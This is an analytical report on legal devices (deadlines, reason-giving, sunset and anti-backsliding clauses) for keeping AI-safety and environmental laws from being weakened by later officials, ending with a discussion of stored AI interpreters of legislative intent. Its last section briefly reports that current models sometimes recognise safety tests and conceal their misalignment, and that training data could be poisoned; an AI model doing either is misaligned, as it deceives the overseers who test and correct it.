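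The presumption has exceptions. A statute can set out when the agency must act, which gives judges a standard to apply. The *Heckler* Court also left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's duties. An official who wanted to avoid such review could decline cases one at a time without announcing a policy. Refusals to make a rule are easier to challenge than refusals to enforce one, though judges give agencies wide latitude in both cases.

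In the EU, a person can bring an action against an institution for failure to act, but must first call on it to act and then wait two months. If the institution states its position in that time, even by refusing, the action generally cannot proceed. Private applicants must also show that the institution failed to adopt a binding measure addressed to them or closely concerning them. A campaign group worried about a model's safety would struggle to show this. The AI Act gives companies that build on another firm's model a right to complain to the AI Office about breaches, but they may be slow to use it because they have a commercial relationship with that firm to protect. The same provision gives members of the public no equivalent right.

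Even impartial judges will shift a regulator's decisions towards laxity under these conditions. Suppose officials make ten decisions a year that are too strict and ten that are too lax. If courts correct six of the strict errors and one of the lax ones, four strict errors and nine lax ones remain. Officials will also learn that a strict decision can tie them up in litigation for years, while a lax one has almost no consequences for them.

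Review of fines under the AI Act has the same weakness. A model provider can challenge a fine before the General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Act gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so judges may reassess a fine and cancel, reduce or increase it. But a case normally reaches them only if the company challenges the fine, and nobody can ask them to increase a fine that the Commission never imposed.

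Litigation can also outlast the officials who brought the case and the technology it concerns. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. The General Court then annulled the fine in 2022, and the Commission lost its final appeal in 2024. Careful review may well have produced the right result, but it took fifteen years, which is longer than modern large language models have existed.

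### Greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act

One unchanged sentence in the American law on vehicle emissions has been read in opposite ways. Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate pollutants from new vehicles that contribute to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Act's definition of welfare includes effects on weather and climate. Presidents have always been able to dismiss the EPA's head without cause, so the history shows how much courts can do when an agency is not independent of politicians.

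In 1999 campaigners asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused in 2003, under President George W. Bush, arguing that Congress had not authorised it to address climate change. Massachusetts and others sued. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. It told the agency to decide on scientific grounds whether the gases endanger the public. The majority thought that Congress had chosen broad words so that new scientific knowledge would not make the Act obsolete.

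This was a rare success against official inaction, but the EPA took more than ten years after the petition to issue its "endangerment finding", in December 2009 under President Obama. The finding covered six gases, and an appeals court upheld it in 2012. It served as the legal basis for vehicle standards under three successive presidents, including Trump in his first term, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*.

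On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, together with all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) sets out the agency's two main grounds. The EPA now reads section 202 as giving it no authority to set standards to address global climate change. It also argues that such standards would be futile because even eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the climate before 2100.

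When the EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, it relied partly on a report by five critics of mainstream climate science (Nilsen 2026, *Trump repeals EPA’s ability to regulate climate pollution*). It then replaced this scientific argument with a legal one, that the Act gives it no power to regulate climate pollution. A later administration could redo a scientific assessment fairly easily, but if the Supreme Court accepted the legal argument, a later EPA could not restore the rules without new legislation. Grist's *Trump Just Killed the EPA’s Ability to Fight Climate Change* describes the repeal as an attempt to stop future presidents from reviving the rules. Officials who disliked an AI safety law could likewise argue in court that their own powers were narrow, and a victory would bind their successors.

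The EPA relies on *Loper Bright* for its new reading of the statute, but the decision may weaken its case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) finds the agency's current arguments weak, because the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007 and *Loper Bright* expressly left earlier interpretations of statutes standing. Its author, a law professor, sympathizes with the EPA's reading and once drafted a brief defending it, but he argues that if the Court was wrong in 2007, Congress should correct the mistake. The EPA's best hope may be that the justices reconsider the 2007 decision. Grist notes that Justices Thomas and Alito have called for that, and *Slaughter* has just shown that the Court will overrule much older cases.

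An official could also make the futility argument about AI, saying that one country's rules hardly reduce a danger that developers elsewhere can create. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument when it ruled that Massachusetts could sue, observing that governments usually deal with large problems in steps. Judges may be more willing to accept the argument when they are deciding whether a particular standard is worth imposing.

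Seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the repeal on 18 February, and a coalition including 24 states sued a month later. In April the appeals court in Washington set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments, according to Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*. Menton, a critic of climate regulation, suspects the court of delaying so that a Democratic president could reverse the policy in 2029. But most of the challengers themselves asked for a 30-day pause on 29 July because the EPA had changed its futility analysis after the public comment period, Menton (2026) reports in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. By mid-August the court still had no timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). If the case is still undecided in January 2029, a new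 administration could ask the judges to put it on hold while the EPA reconsiders the same sentence.

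## Deadlines, reporting duties, reviews and expiry dates

Judges can end an official's protection from dismissal and seldom help when an agency does nothing. Legislators therefore also try to control later officials through the statute, by setting dates, requiring published reasons, letting outsiders sue and limiting how officials may change a rule.

The best-known theory of these devices comes from three American scholars, Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast. In 1987 they argued that procedures can keep an agency close to the wishes of the coalition that passed the law, even if no legislator watches the agency's work. Their 1989 paper, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, restated the argument and explained why legislators cannot simply wait until an agency strays and then correct it.

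An agency can break up the coalition behind a law by changing the policy that its members would be negotiating from. Suppose that on a scale of strictness the House wants 4, the Senate 6 and the president 8, and they agree on 6. If the agency enforces the law at 8, the president will veto any correction. If it enforces the law at 10, all three want something lower, but the original bargain of 6 is now the least strict policy the president will accept, so they will probably settle between 6 and 8.

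Controls that work in advance avoid this problem. If an agency must announce a change, invite comments and publish a record, the groups that gained from the law have time to warn their allies in the legislature. McCubbins and colleagues call this a "fire alarm". Procedures can also "stack the deck" for those groups, for example through the burden of proof. At the time, American law required drug companies to prove that a product was safe, but required regulators to prove that a chemical was dangerous. The agency should also run on "autopilot", adjusting as the favoured groups change their views, without a new statute.

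This theory suits a law with organised beneficiaries. If a favoured group disappears, McCubbins and colleagues expect policy to drift and politicians not to mind, since they no longer have those constituents to please. A law against AI catastrophes benefits a scattered public, including people not yet born. They may never organise to raise the alarm, while the developers will comment on every proposal.

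### A test in Medicare

Few scholars had tested the deck-stacking claim when Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. In 1989 Congress ordered a new schedule of doctors' fees. The old system based payments on what doctors had charged, so they could differ widely between cities. According to *Physician Payment Reform*, the prevailing charge for a hip replacement in 1984 was $1,547 in Washington and $4,126 in New York. The new schedule would raise some doctors' fees and cut others.

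Medicare's administrators took public comments before they settled the details. Balla found that they responded more to doctors expecting fee cuts than to doctors who stood to gain. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the procedure favoured the groups Congress wanted to help.

He left open the possibility that Congress had influence through other channels, and one procedure at one agency cannot refute the whole theory. But the result suggests that a comment period does little to protect a law's beneficiaries. People about to lose money have a strong reason to comment, as would an AI developer facing an expensive test.

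### Deadlines

American agencies must normally act "within a reasonable time", and Congress can replace that vague duty with a fixed date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains. A deadline also helps the politicians who passed the law. If the agency writes its rules quickly, they are still in office to supervise it, and opponents who take office later inherit finished rules that take time and effort to undo.

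*A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath 2019) tested whether legislators think this way, using American laws from 1995 to 2014 and data on how quickly agencies finished rules from 1997 to 2014. Congress set deadlines more often when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster in those periods, and faster still when they had a deadline. One would expect this if a coalition knows it will lose power and wants to guard against both bureaucratic and coalitional drift.

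Elections put agencies under time pressure even when the statute sets no deadline. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules that the previous administration finished in its last months, and the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again. *How the Biden EPA beat the clock on regs* (E&E News) reported that senior EPA officials warned the agency's head in 2022 that they needed to move faster for this reason. *Murky deadline looms for Biden's regs* (Bogardus, 2024) reported that by March 2024 agencies were rushing to finish, though nobody knew the exact cut-off date.

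Agencies still miss most of their deadlines. A think tank's analysis of government data, summarised in the R Street Institute's *Study*, found that agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines between 1995 and 2014 and met fewer than half. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites an audit in which the EPA was late on 256 of 338 actions required by the 1990 clean-air amendments. She also cites an average delay of 386 days across agencies, or 508 days for significant rules. These figures are compatible with MacDonald and McGrath's results, because a deadline can speed up a rule even if the agency issues it a year late.

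Missing a deadline is weak evidence that officials are disloyal to a law's aims. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required more than 400 rules on short deadlines, and agencies had written only 224 of them by May 2023. Legislators disagreed about whether to blame the agencies or the deadlines. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Doherty, 2019) treats delay as a management problem, in which officials time their rules according to what is politically feasible and what their staff can handle.

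Congress sometimes adds a "hammer", a strict default that takes effect if the agency is late. The hazardous-waste law of 1984 set at least 44 deadlines for the EPA, according to Mastrodimos (2023). For some of them, a ban on burying untreated waste would take effect automatically if the EPA was late. The industry would otherwise have welcomed delay, but it dreaded the ban, so it had a reason to want the rules on time. The EPA met the last of these deadlines in May 1990. For AI, the default might bar developers from releasing any model above the threshold until the regulator has published its testing rules.

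Hammers, the statutory defaults that take effect if an agency misses a deadline, can pull staff away from other urgent work, and a legislature that could write a good default might not have needed the agency. Wu therefore proposes a reward instead, under which courts would review a rule less closely if the agency finished it on time. She warns against this where the agency and Congress have strongly conflicting aims. Deadlines control when officials act much better than they control what officials decide, so a hostile regulator could earn the lighter review by publishing a worthless rule on time.

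### Published reasons

A duty to give reasons addresses the content of a decision. When Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1977, it required the EPA to keep a fuller written record and explain the basis for each rule more clearly. Later critics can challenge specific points in such a record, and the record can stop a new government from dropping a safety rule just because it dislikes the rule.

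In the leading example, the Carter administration ordered carmakers in 1977 to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, reasoning that most companies would choose automatic belts that drivers could detach and leave unused. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set the cancellation aside. All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to explain why it had not simply required airbags. The following year the government issued a new version of the requirement, which phased in automatic protection starting with the 1987 models.

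The protection is limited, because officials can go back and write better reasons. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that an agency changing its policy need not show that the new policy is better than the old one, only that the law allows it and there are good reasons for it. Officials may also try to avoid the procedure. The White House budget office has urged agencies to skip public comment when they repeal rules, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. If agencies do so, outsiders may be able to raise the alarm only after a rule has been repealed.

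### The right to sue

Somebody has to enforce deadlines and requirements to give reasons. American courts may "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but Sylvester (2024) describes them as split over missed deadlines. Some automatically order a late agency to act, while others treat the missed date as one factor among several and may allow more delay.

A successful lawsuit over a missed deadline often gets the agency to act. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a case in which an environmental group sued the EPA over regulations that were six years late. The judge called the delay "egregious" and set new dates. Agencies meet almost 80% of the deadlines that courts set, according to the R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015). They may meet more of these than of Congress's deadlines partly because judges choose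 more realistic dates. If nobody has standing to sue, the only remedy may be another law.

Lawsuits can also take a law beyond what the legislators who passed it agreed to. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national limits on pollution but did not say clearly whether air already cleaner than the limits could get dirtier. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a court required the EPA to prevent "significant deterioration" in areas with cleaner air. McCubbins and colleagues argue that members of Congress had not expected this reading and could no longer restore their original bargain, because enough of them preferred the new policy. Congress wrote a version of it into the Act in 1977. A right to sue therefore protects the purpose that a plaintiff can persuade a judge to find in the law, which may be stricter than the one the legislators agreed on.

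### Reviews and expiry dates

Other fields have long used review clauses like those in the AI statutes. The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act require the EPA to review every national drinking-water standard at least once every six years. In its first review, which ended in 2003, the agency examined 69 standards and chose one to revise. It finished the revision in 2013. The other 68 may have been sound, but a duty to review does not oblige officials to change anything, so an agency can comply for decades while an outdated standard stays in force.

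A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law expires unless they renew it. Thomas Jefferson suggested in a 1789 letter to James Madison that every law should lapse after nineteen years, arguing that the dead have no right to govern the living. Madison replied that regular expiry would create constant uncertainty.

A safety law can expire without anyone deciding to end it. A United States programme required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked quick approval in the Senate. The programme's authority expired that month, and federal inspectors could no longer enforce its requirements.

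A law's survival can depend heavily on whether it continues or lapses when lawmakers do nothing. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to renew or repeal a law, and each is hostile to it a third of the time, independently of the others. All three will be friendly about 30% of the time and hostile about 4% of the time. A law that needs renewal therefore has about a 70% chance of lapsing at its expiry date, whereas a permanent law would have about a 4% chance of being repealed at that point. In reality one party often controls all three, which narrows the gap.

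That default is useful when the main fear is overreach. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers, some of them temporary. By the time one of these was about to expire in 2015, the public had learned that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and its supporters had to accept an end to bulk collection to get it renewed. Drafters of an AI law could likewise put expiry dates only on exemptions and emergency powers, and make the safety duties permanent.

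### Standards that officials can only tighten

The federal law on appliance efficiency contains the clearest American anti-backsliding clause, which bars the Energy Department from adopting a new standard that lets a product use more energy than the old one allowed. In January 2001, at the end of the Clinton administration, the department issued a rule requiring new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to replace this with a 20% improvement before the rule took effect. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the clause forbade the change, and the stricter standard applied from 2006.

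Such a clause protects a number much better than it protects the wording that determines how the number applies. Since the 1990s, federal law has limited showerheads to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. In 2020 the first Trump administration decided that each nozzle in a multi-nozzle shower counted as a separate showerhead, so the whole fixture could use several times as much. The Biden administration reversed this in 2021, and President Trump ordered the change back in 2025. A regulator that could not raise an AI law's compute threshold might similarly reinterpret which computation counts towards it.

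The clause can also make officials too cautious. Conscientious officials who are unsure whether a stricter standard will work may decide not to try it if they cannot undo a mistake. The Clean Water Act handles this better. A factory's new discharge permit generally may not be looser than its old one, but there are exceptions, including for some technical mistakes and for new information that would have justified a looser limit when the old permit was issued. Revised regulations do not count as new information, so a new government cannot trigger that exception by rewriting them. A permit issued under an exception must still meet a minimum standard.

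### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain combined several of these devices in the Climate Change Act 2008. The Act originally required an 80% cut in greenhouse-gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to net zero, meaning that Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. Every five years the government must also set a "carbon budget", a legal cap on emissions over a five-year period that begins about twelve years later.

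The Climate Change Committee, an independent body, advises on each budget and monitors progress, a duty it describes in its *CCC Mitigation Monitoring Framework*. The government must respond to the committee's yearly reports and publish its reasons if it sets a different budget from the one the committee recommends. Ministers may change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly since Parliament approved it, and they must first ask the committee for advice.

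The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) finds that Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and is well on track for the fourth. Emissions are now half their 1990 level. But Britain also has a 2030 pledge under the Paris climate agreement, separate from the Act's budgets, and the committee found credible plans for only 44% of the further cuts needed to meet it and no plans at all for 17%.

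These results do not show how much the Act achieved, because other policies and cheaper technology also contributed. Almost half of the cuts since 2008 came from electricity supply, where coal disappeared and renewable power grew. Parliament set the fourth and fifth budgets when the goal was an 80% cut, so a government can meet both and still be off course for net zero. The committee says they must be "over-achieved", but the Act does not require that. A fixed target written twelve years ahead can become a poor proxy for its goal, as a compute threshold can.

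The duty to explain had most effect when campaigners went to court to enforce it. In 2022 the High Court found the government's net-zero strategy unlawful, partly because it did not tell Parliament enough about how its policies would add up to the required emissions cuts. In 2024 the court also ruled against the replacement plan. The government published a third plan in October 2025, which the Climate Change Committee says projects slower cuts from road transport and buildings than the second. The lawsuits made ministers show their calculations but could not make them choose more ambitious policies.

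The Act is less politically secure than it was. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. Ward (2025) disputed her case in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. The Labour government went ahead with the seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, which follows the committee's advice and requires a cut of about 87%. Beament reported in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that the Conservatives and Reform UK had promised to drop net-zero policies. Holder reported in *'A decisive moment'* that the House of Commons comfortably approved the budget in June 2026 with Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green votes.

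A Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, then planned to propose a repeal bill on 2 September, according to the UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026). Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who opposes repeal, writes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that his party dropped the plan the night before. Heylings thought the reason might have been procedural, because Bowie had just joined his party's front bench and such motions are for backbenchers.

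The Act has lasted through several changes of prime minister and two changes of governing party, but any future majority in Parliament can repeal it. Its devices make it hard for a government to depart from it quietly, since one that falls behind faces a critical public report every year. They offer little protection against a party that campaigns openly for repeal and wins. Public support may also depend on who pays. Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government* summarises a report in which a committee of MPs warned that consent cannot be assumed where people bear the costs early and unevenly but the benefits come later.

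### Should the first authors bind anyone?

Some critics think that a party elected on a promise to repeal a technology law should be able to repeal it, and that the legislators who first wrote the law deserve no special protection. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that these legislators usually act in a panic. People marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, as they did with the printing press, comic books and video games. In Dickinson's account, early legislators cannot know how the technology will develop, and the largest companies help to write the rules. The rules then "ossify", because the procedures for changing them are so slow and legally risky that agencies stop trying. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, which judges can apply to new cases one at a time.

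His argument is strongest against detailed rules written early, and deadlines make that problem worse. An agency that must finish in its first year writes its rules when the coalition is strongest but the agency knows least. But he underrates a benefit of ossification. The procedures that slow a faithful agency's updates also slow a hostile agency's repeal, as the Reagan administration found when it tried to repeal the airbag requirement.

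The main reply to Dickinson is that some harms are irreversible. Negligence law mostly works by making the responsible party pay afterwards, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and compensation does not help people who have died. A mistaken rule, by contrast, can be repealed. Suppose such a rule costs €1 billion a year and takes ten years to repeal, for a total of €10 billion. If the disaster it guards against would cost €2 trillion, the rule is worth that price if it lowers the chance of disaster over the decade by at least half a percentage point.

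This reply has limits too, because a strict rule that delays a useful medicine may cause deaths that are just as permanent. The calculation also depends on risk estimates, and honest officials can disagree about those by a factor of a hundred. Irreversibility therefore supports binding later officials on a few very large dangers, but gives much less support to protecting every detail of an early statute.

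The table compares how well each device protects a law's purpose against lax officials and how easily officials can still correct a mistake.

| Device | Protection against laxity | Room to correct a rule that is too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline alone | Weak, since officials can be late or write a feeble rule | Good |
| Deadline with a strict default | Strong until the agency acts | Fair, if the agency can replace the default |
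| Published reasons | Moderate, if a court will check them | Good |
| Right to sue | Strong on clear duties, weak on vague ones | Fair |
| Scheduled review | Weak alone | Good |
| Sunset clause on the whole law | Harmful, since inaction ends the law | Very good |
| Sunset clause on exemptions | Strong | Fair, since officials must keep renewing them |
| Absolute anti-backsliding clause | Strong on numbers | Poor |
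| Anti-backsliding clause with exceptions | Fairly strong | Good |

The most promising designs limit the grounds on which officials may loosen a rule. The Clean Water Act's exceptions and the British conditions for changing a carbon budget both work this way. An AI law could let the regulator tighten its compute threshold through the ordinary procedure, but loosen it only after an independent panel had published its advice and the regulator had identified new evidence about the danger. A change of government or a complaint about cost would not justify loosening it. The regulator would have to review the threshold every two years, and companies and members of the public could sue if it missed a deadline. A determined government could still appoint a compliant panel, but it would have to do so in public and defend the panel's evidence in court.

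## Using AI systems to hold officials to a law's purpose

Deadlines, expert panels and rights to sue all depend on people who take office after a law passes, and those people may read it differently from the legislators who passed it. Legislators might avoid this problem by teaching an AI system what they meant and storing it unchanged for officials to consult decades later. The idea is still mostly theoretical, but some judges already ask chatbots what legal words mean, and researchers have tested how well the language models behind chatbots apply rules.

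### The case for a stored interpreter

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* that this is feasible. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and mostly leave aside whether anyone would build an institution that does this. They consider institutions that could last for millions of years, so upholding a law for thirty years is a much less demanding case.

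On their account, human institutions drift partly because leaders age and die, and their successors hold different views. Written texts slow this drift, but they record too little to prevent it. Even readers who want to follow the Bible's writers can't find out what those writers would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, so each generation has to interpret the text for itself.

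An AI system could preserve far more detail about what a law's authors intended than the statute does. Before being stored, it could question them at length about the law's purpose and about borderline cases, such as whether a model that escapes during a test counts as being on the market. Engineers could then keep many copies of the system and correct any damaged copy by comparing it with the others. If each copy has a 1% chance of a particular error, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 times, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

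**Executing intentions.** An AI system whose goals are stored perfectly may still come to apply them differently as it learns about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore start a fresh copy for each difficult question and tell it only what it needs to know. Because the way someone summarises the facts could slant the answer, they would give the facts to several copies in different orders and treat disagreement between the copies as a warning. This assumes that developers can give an AI system the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this step as less certain than the other two, but suggests that solving a fairly easy version of the problem would be enough, since the system could be slow and expensive and need not be more capable than a human.

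The institution in the paper can prevent disruption because it has uncontested military and economic power, and because loyal AI systems do all its essential work and watch everyone else as closely as necessary. An AI regulator would have no such power, and a democracy should not want it to. A later government could repeal the AI interpreter's authority or stop paying for its computers. For an ordinary statute, the argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that AI could keep the legislators' intentions available, but could not make a hostile government follow them. The paper also describes an institution that resists every change except those made through approved routes, such as voting. This version suits a safety law better, because officials could not reinterpret the law but the legislature could still amend it.

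Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives a shorter version in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. Decision-makers would align an AGI with a constitution, empower it to enforce that constitution, and store copies in several places. They would periodically reload the original to check whether the AGIs doing the daily work still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the US Constitution, and treating their views as decisive.

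The real Madison and Hamilton would sometimes have disagreed. Within four years of the Constitutional Convention, Hamilton argued that Congress could charter a national bank, and Madison argued that it could not. The coalition behind an AI law would have similar disagreements. Legislators often settle on a vague phrase because they cannot agree on a precise one, and a long interview about borderline cases would expose their disagreement, perhaps before they had passed the law. An honest interpreter would sometimes have to report that the coalition never agreed on an answer, and officials would again have to decide for themselves.

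### Adviser, auditor or judge

How reliable the system must be depends on its role. It could advise officials, audit their decisions, or give interpretations that bind them.

Judges have already used chatbots as advisers. In a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, though the answer did not affect the outcome. Supporters expect such tools to make interpretation cheaper and more consistent, and to stop judges from picking whichever dictionary suits them, according to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026). But a judge who privately runs a contract through a model has in effect commissioned an expert report that neither side can cross-examine, as *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) points out. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by publishing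 its questions and the model's answers before it decides.

An AI auditor would check decisions after officials had made them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that society could agree on a model built on publicly debated principles and use it to check judges' reasoning, which would constrain their discretion. Suppose a regulator ran the same stored model on its decisions every year. The model's answers differ from the officials' in 10% of cases in 2028 and 35% in 2040, nearly always because the officials were more lenient. Even a model that somewhat misinterprets the law can reveal drift this way, because if its errors are the same in both years, the increase must come from the officials or the cases. The main difficulty is that a model from 2028 may be unreliable on the technology of 2040, so the regulator would need to include some cases of a familiar kind.

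A binding interpreter, as in Forethought's proposal, would have to be much more accurate. In the spatial model, it would act like a protected agency and produce the same outcome under every government. If hostile governments held office a third of the time, that outcome would have to be within about 2.4 points of the coalition's ideal of 7 for the interpreter to serve the coalition better than an agency that followed each government.

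### How well language models read rules

It is easiest to test whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 invented insurance disputes to 15 models, wording each question in nine ways. For example, they reversed "yes or no" or asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgement under all nine wordings. When asked the plainest version of the question, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

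GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, did better than that total suggests. All nine wordings led it to the same judgement in only five disputes, but at least eight did so in about half of all the disputes. One of the nine was a double negative, which is hard for people too. With the best wording, GPT-4's answers predicted the human majority 83% of the time, while always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. The 83% overstates its accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" knowing the human answers. In one dispute, an artist's cracked bathtub leaked paint through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured treating this as damage from an "internal source" of water, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered it.

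Models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in 500 hard questions from real cases. Each model sometimes named different winners when given the same question more than once, even with its randomness setting at zero.

Newer models look better in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025, revised August 2026). The researchers used cases of a kind psychologists use to separate a rule's text from its purpose, such as a squawking parrot in a restaurant that bans dogs so that customers aren't disturbed. To rule out memorisation, they wrote new cases after the first group of models had finished training. They also collected answers from 115 people. The models responded to both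 text and purpose, as people did. People gave slightly less weight to the text in the new cases than in the old ones, which the researchers had not expected, and the models shifted in the same direction.

Nunes and colleagues then tested four newer models with different instructions and with the rating scale reversed. The correlation between the models' average ratings and people's had a median of about 0.91 and never fell below 0.775. This is compatible with the instability in the other studies, because averaging over many runs hides changes in individual answers. That instability would still matter to a company under investigation, because it would receive only one answer, and a different wording might have cleared it.

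Agreement with ordinary readers is also an imperfect goal for a safety law. Most people in the earlier experiments enforced a rule's text in harmless cases and excused harmful conduct that the text did not cover, so a model that matched them exactly would do the same. The models' ratings also varied less than people's, which helps consistency but could hide disagreement among reasonable readers. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models, gave less weight to the text when the researchers let it reason for longer, though most of the others showed no clear change. A law that relied on a model would therefore have to specify its settings too.

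Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 American federal judges who had taken part in an earlier experiment. All of them decided the same invented war-crimes appeal, in versions that varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges a little but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner discussed another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply. He said the models made no mistakes and the judges were inconsistent. He was not wholly reassured, because law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

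Such rigidity would be useful against an official who spares a local employer, but it would do harm once a compute threshold no longer tracked danger, because the model might keep applying it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) doubt that current systems can handle purposive reasoning that draws on broad principles such as justice and fairness. The cases Nunes and colleagues used were easier because each rule had one stated purpose.

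Tests on the EU AI Act suggest that models may help least where officials have most discretion. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that the Act describes its prohibited and high-risk categories in some detail, but that the line between limited and minimal risk is unclear and the choice of keywords can change a classification. Another test, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), includes a question on when a model counts as having systemic risk. It measures answers against the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, so it leaves out the Omnibus that took effect in July. A model stored to interpret the law would also become outdated unless someone updated it with amendments, and whoever did so could influence its answers.

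### Objections to relying on the system

The system may not hold the values its makers intended. Kolt and colleagues note that current models sometimes recognise safety tests and conceal their misalignment. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers could simulate very many situations and examine the system's internal workings, but they accept that it might misbehave only in situations the testers cannot reproduce. Consulting more copies of the system helps only with random mistakes. If nine copies each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong about 2% of the time, but if all nine learned the same mistaken reading, they will all give the same wrong answer. A court also cannot rely on the system's explanations to find such errors because, as Posner noted, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

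A second danger is that whoever controls the system gains power over the law. Lawyers and judges could search for a prompt that gives the answer they want, and litigants might even corrupt the training data, according to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025). A government could go further and replace the model with one trained to be lenient, calling it an upgrade. Forethought's scattered copies would partly address this. If the legislature, the courts and an independent auditor each held a copy, none could alter the model without the others noticing. Publishing the model would let anyone check it, but companies could then test thousands of descriptions of their conduct until the model approved one. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) warns more generally that legal doctrine could become centralised and brittle. A single model would repeat a bad interpretation everywhere, whereas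 today one official's bad interpretation may affect a few cases before a colleague or judge rejects it.

Perfect enforcement would also remove flexibility that makes laws tolerable. Officials overlook trivial breaches, give companies time to fix problems, and let guide dogs into restaurants despite a rule against dogs. Legislators write broad prohibitions partly because they expect this restraint. An AI system that detected and punished every literal breach would make the law much harsher than legislators intended, and so would depart from its purpose. The best reply from defenders of such systems is that a detailed record of legislators' intentions could include the exceptions. But legislators cannot list exceptions for circumstances they have not imagined, and some people object to letting them bind later generations at all. Keeping interpretation separate from enforcement would help, because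 an official could accept the system's interpretation and still decide, with published reasons, that a breach did not deserve a penalty.

For an AI safety law, the most awkward objection is that the regulated companies would probably supply the AI system that interprets it. Kolt and colleagues point out that these companies already write the specifications that guide their models' behaviour, often with little public scrutiny. In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid reported emissions just below the legal limit, and a developer would have a similar interest in a model that read safety duties narrowly. A company's views on regulation could also bias the model unintentionally, through its training. Outsiders would struggle to detect either kind of bias. Daniel Ho, who ran the food-inspection trial in King County, complains in Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem*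 that little is known about how often legal AI systems make mistakes, or what kind they make.

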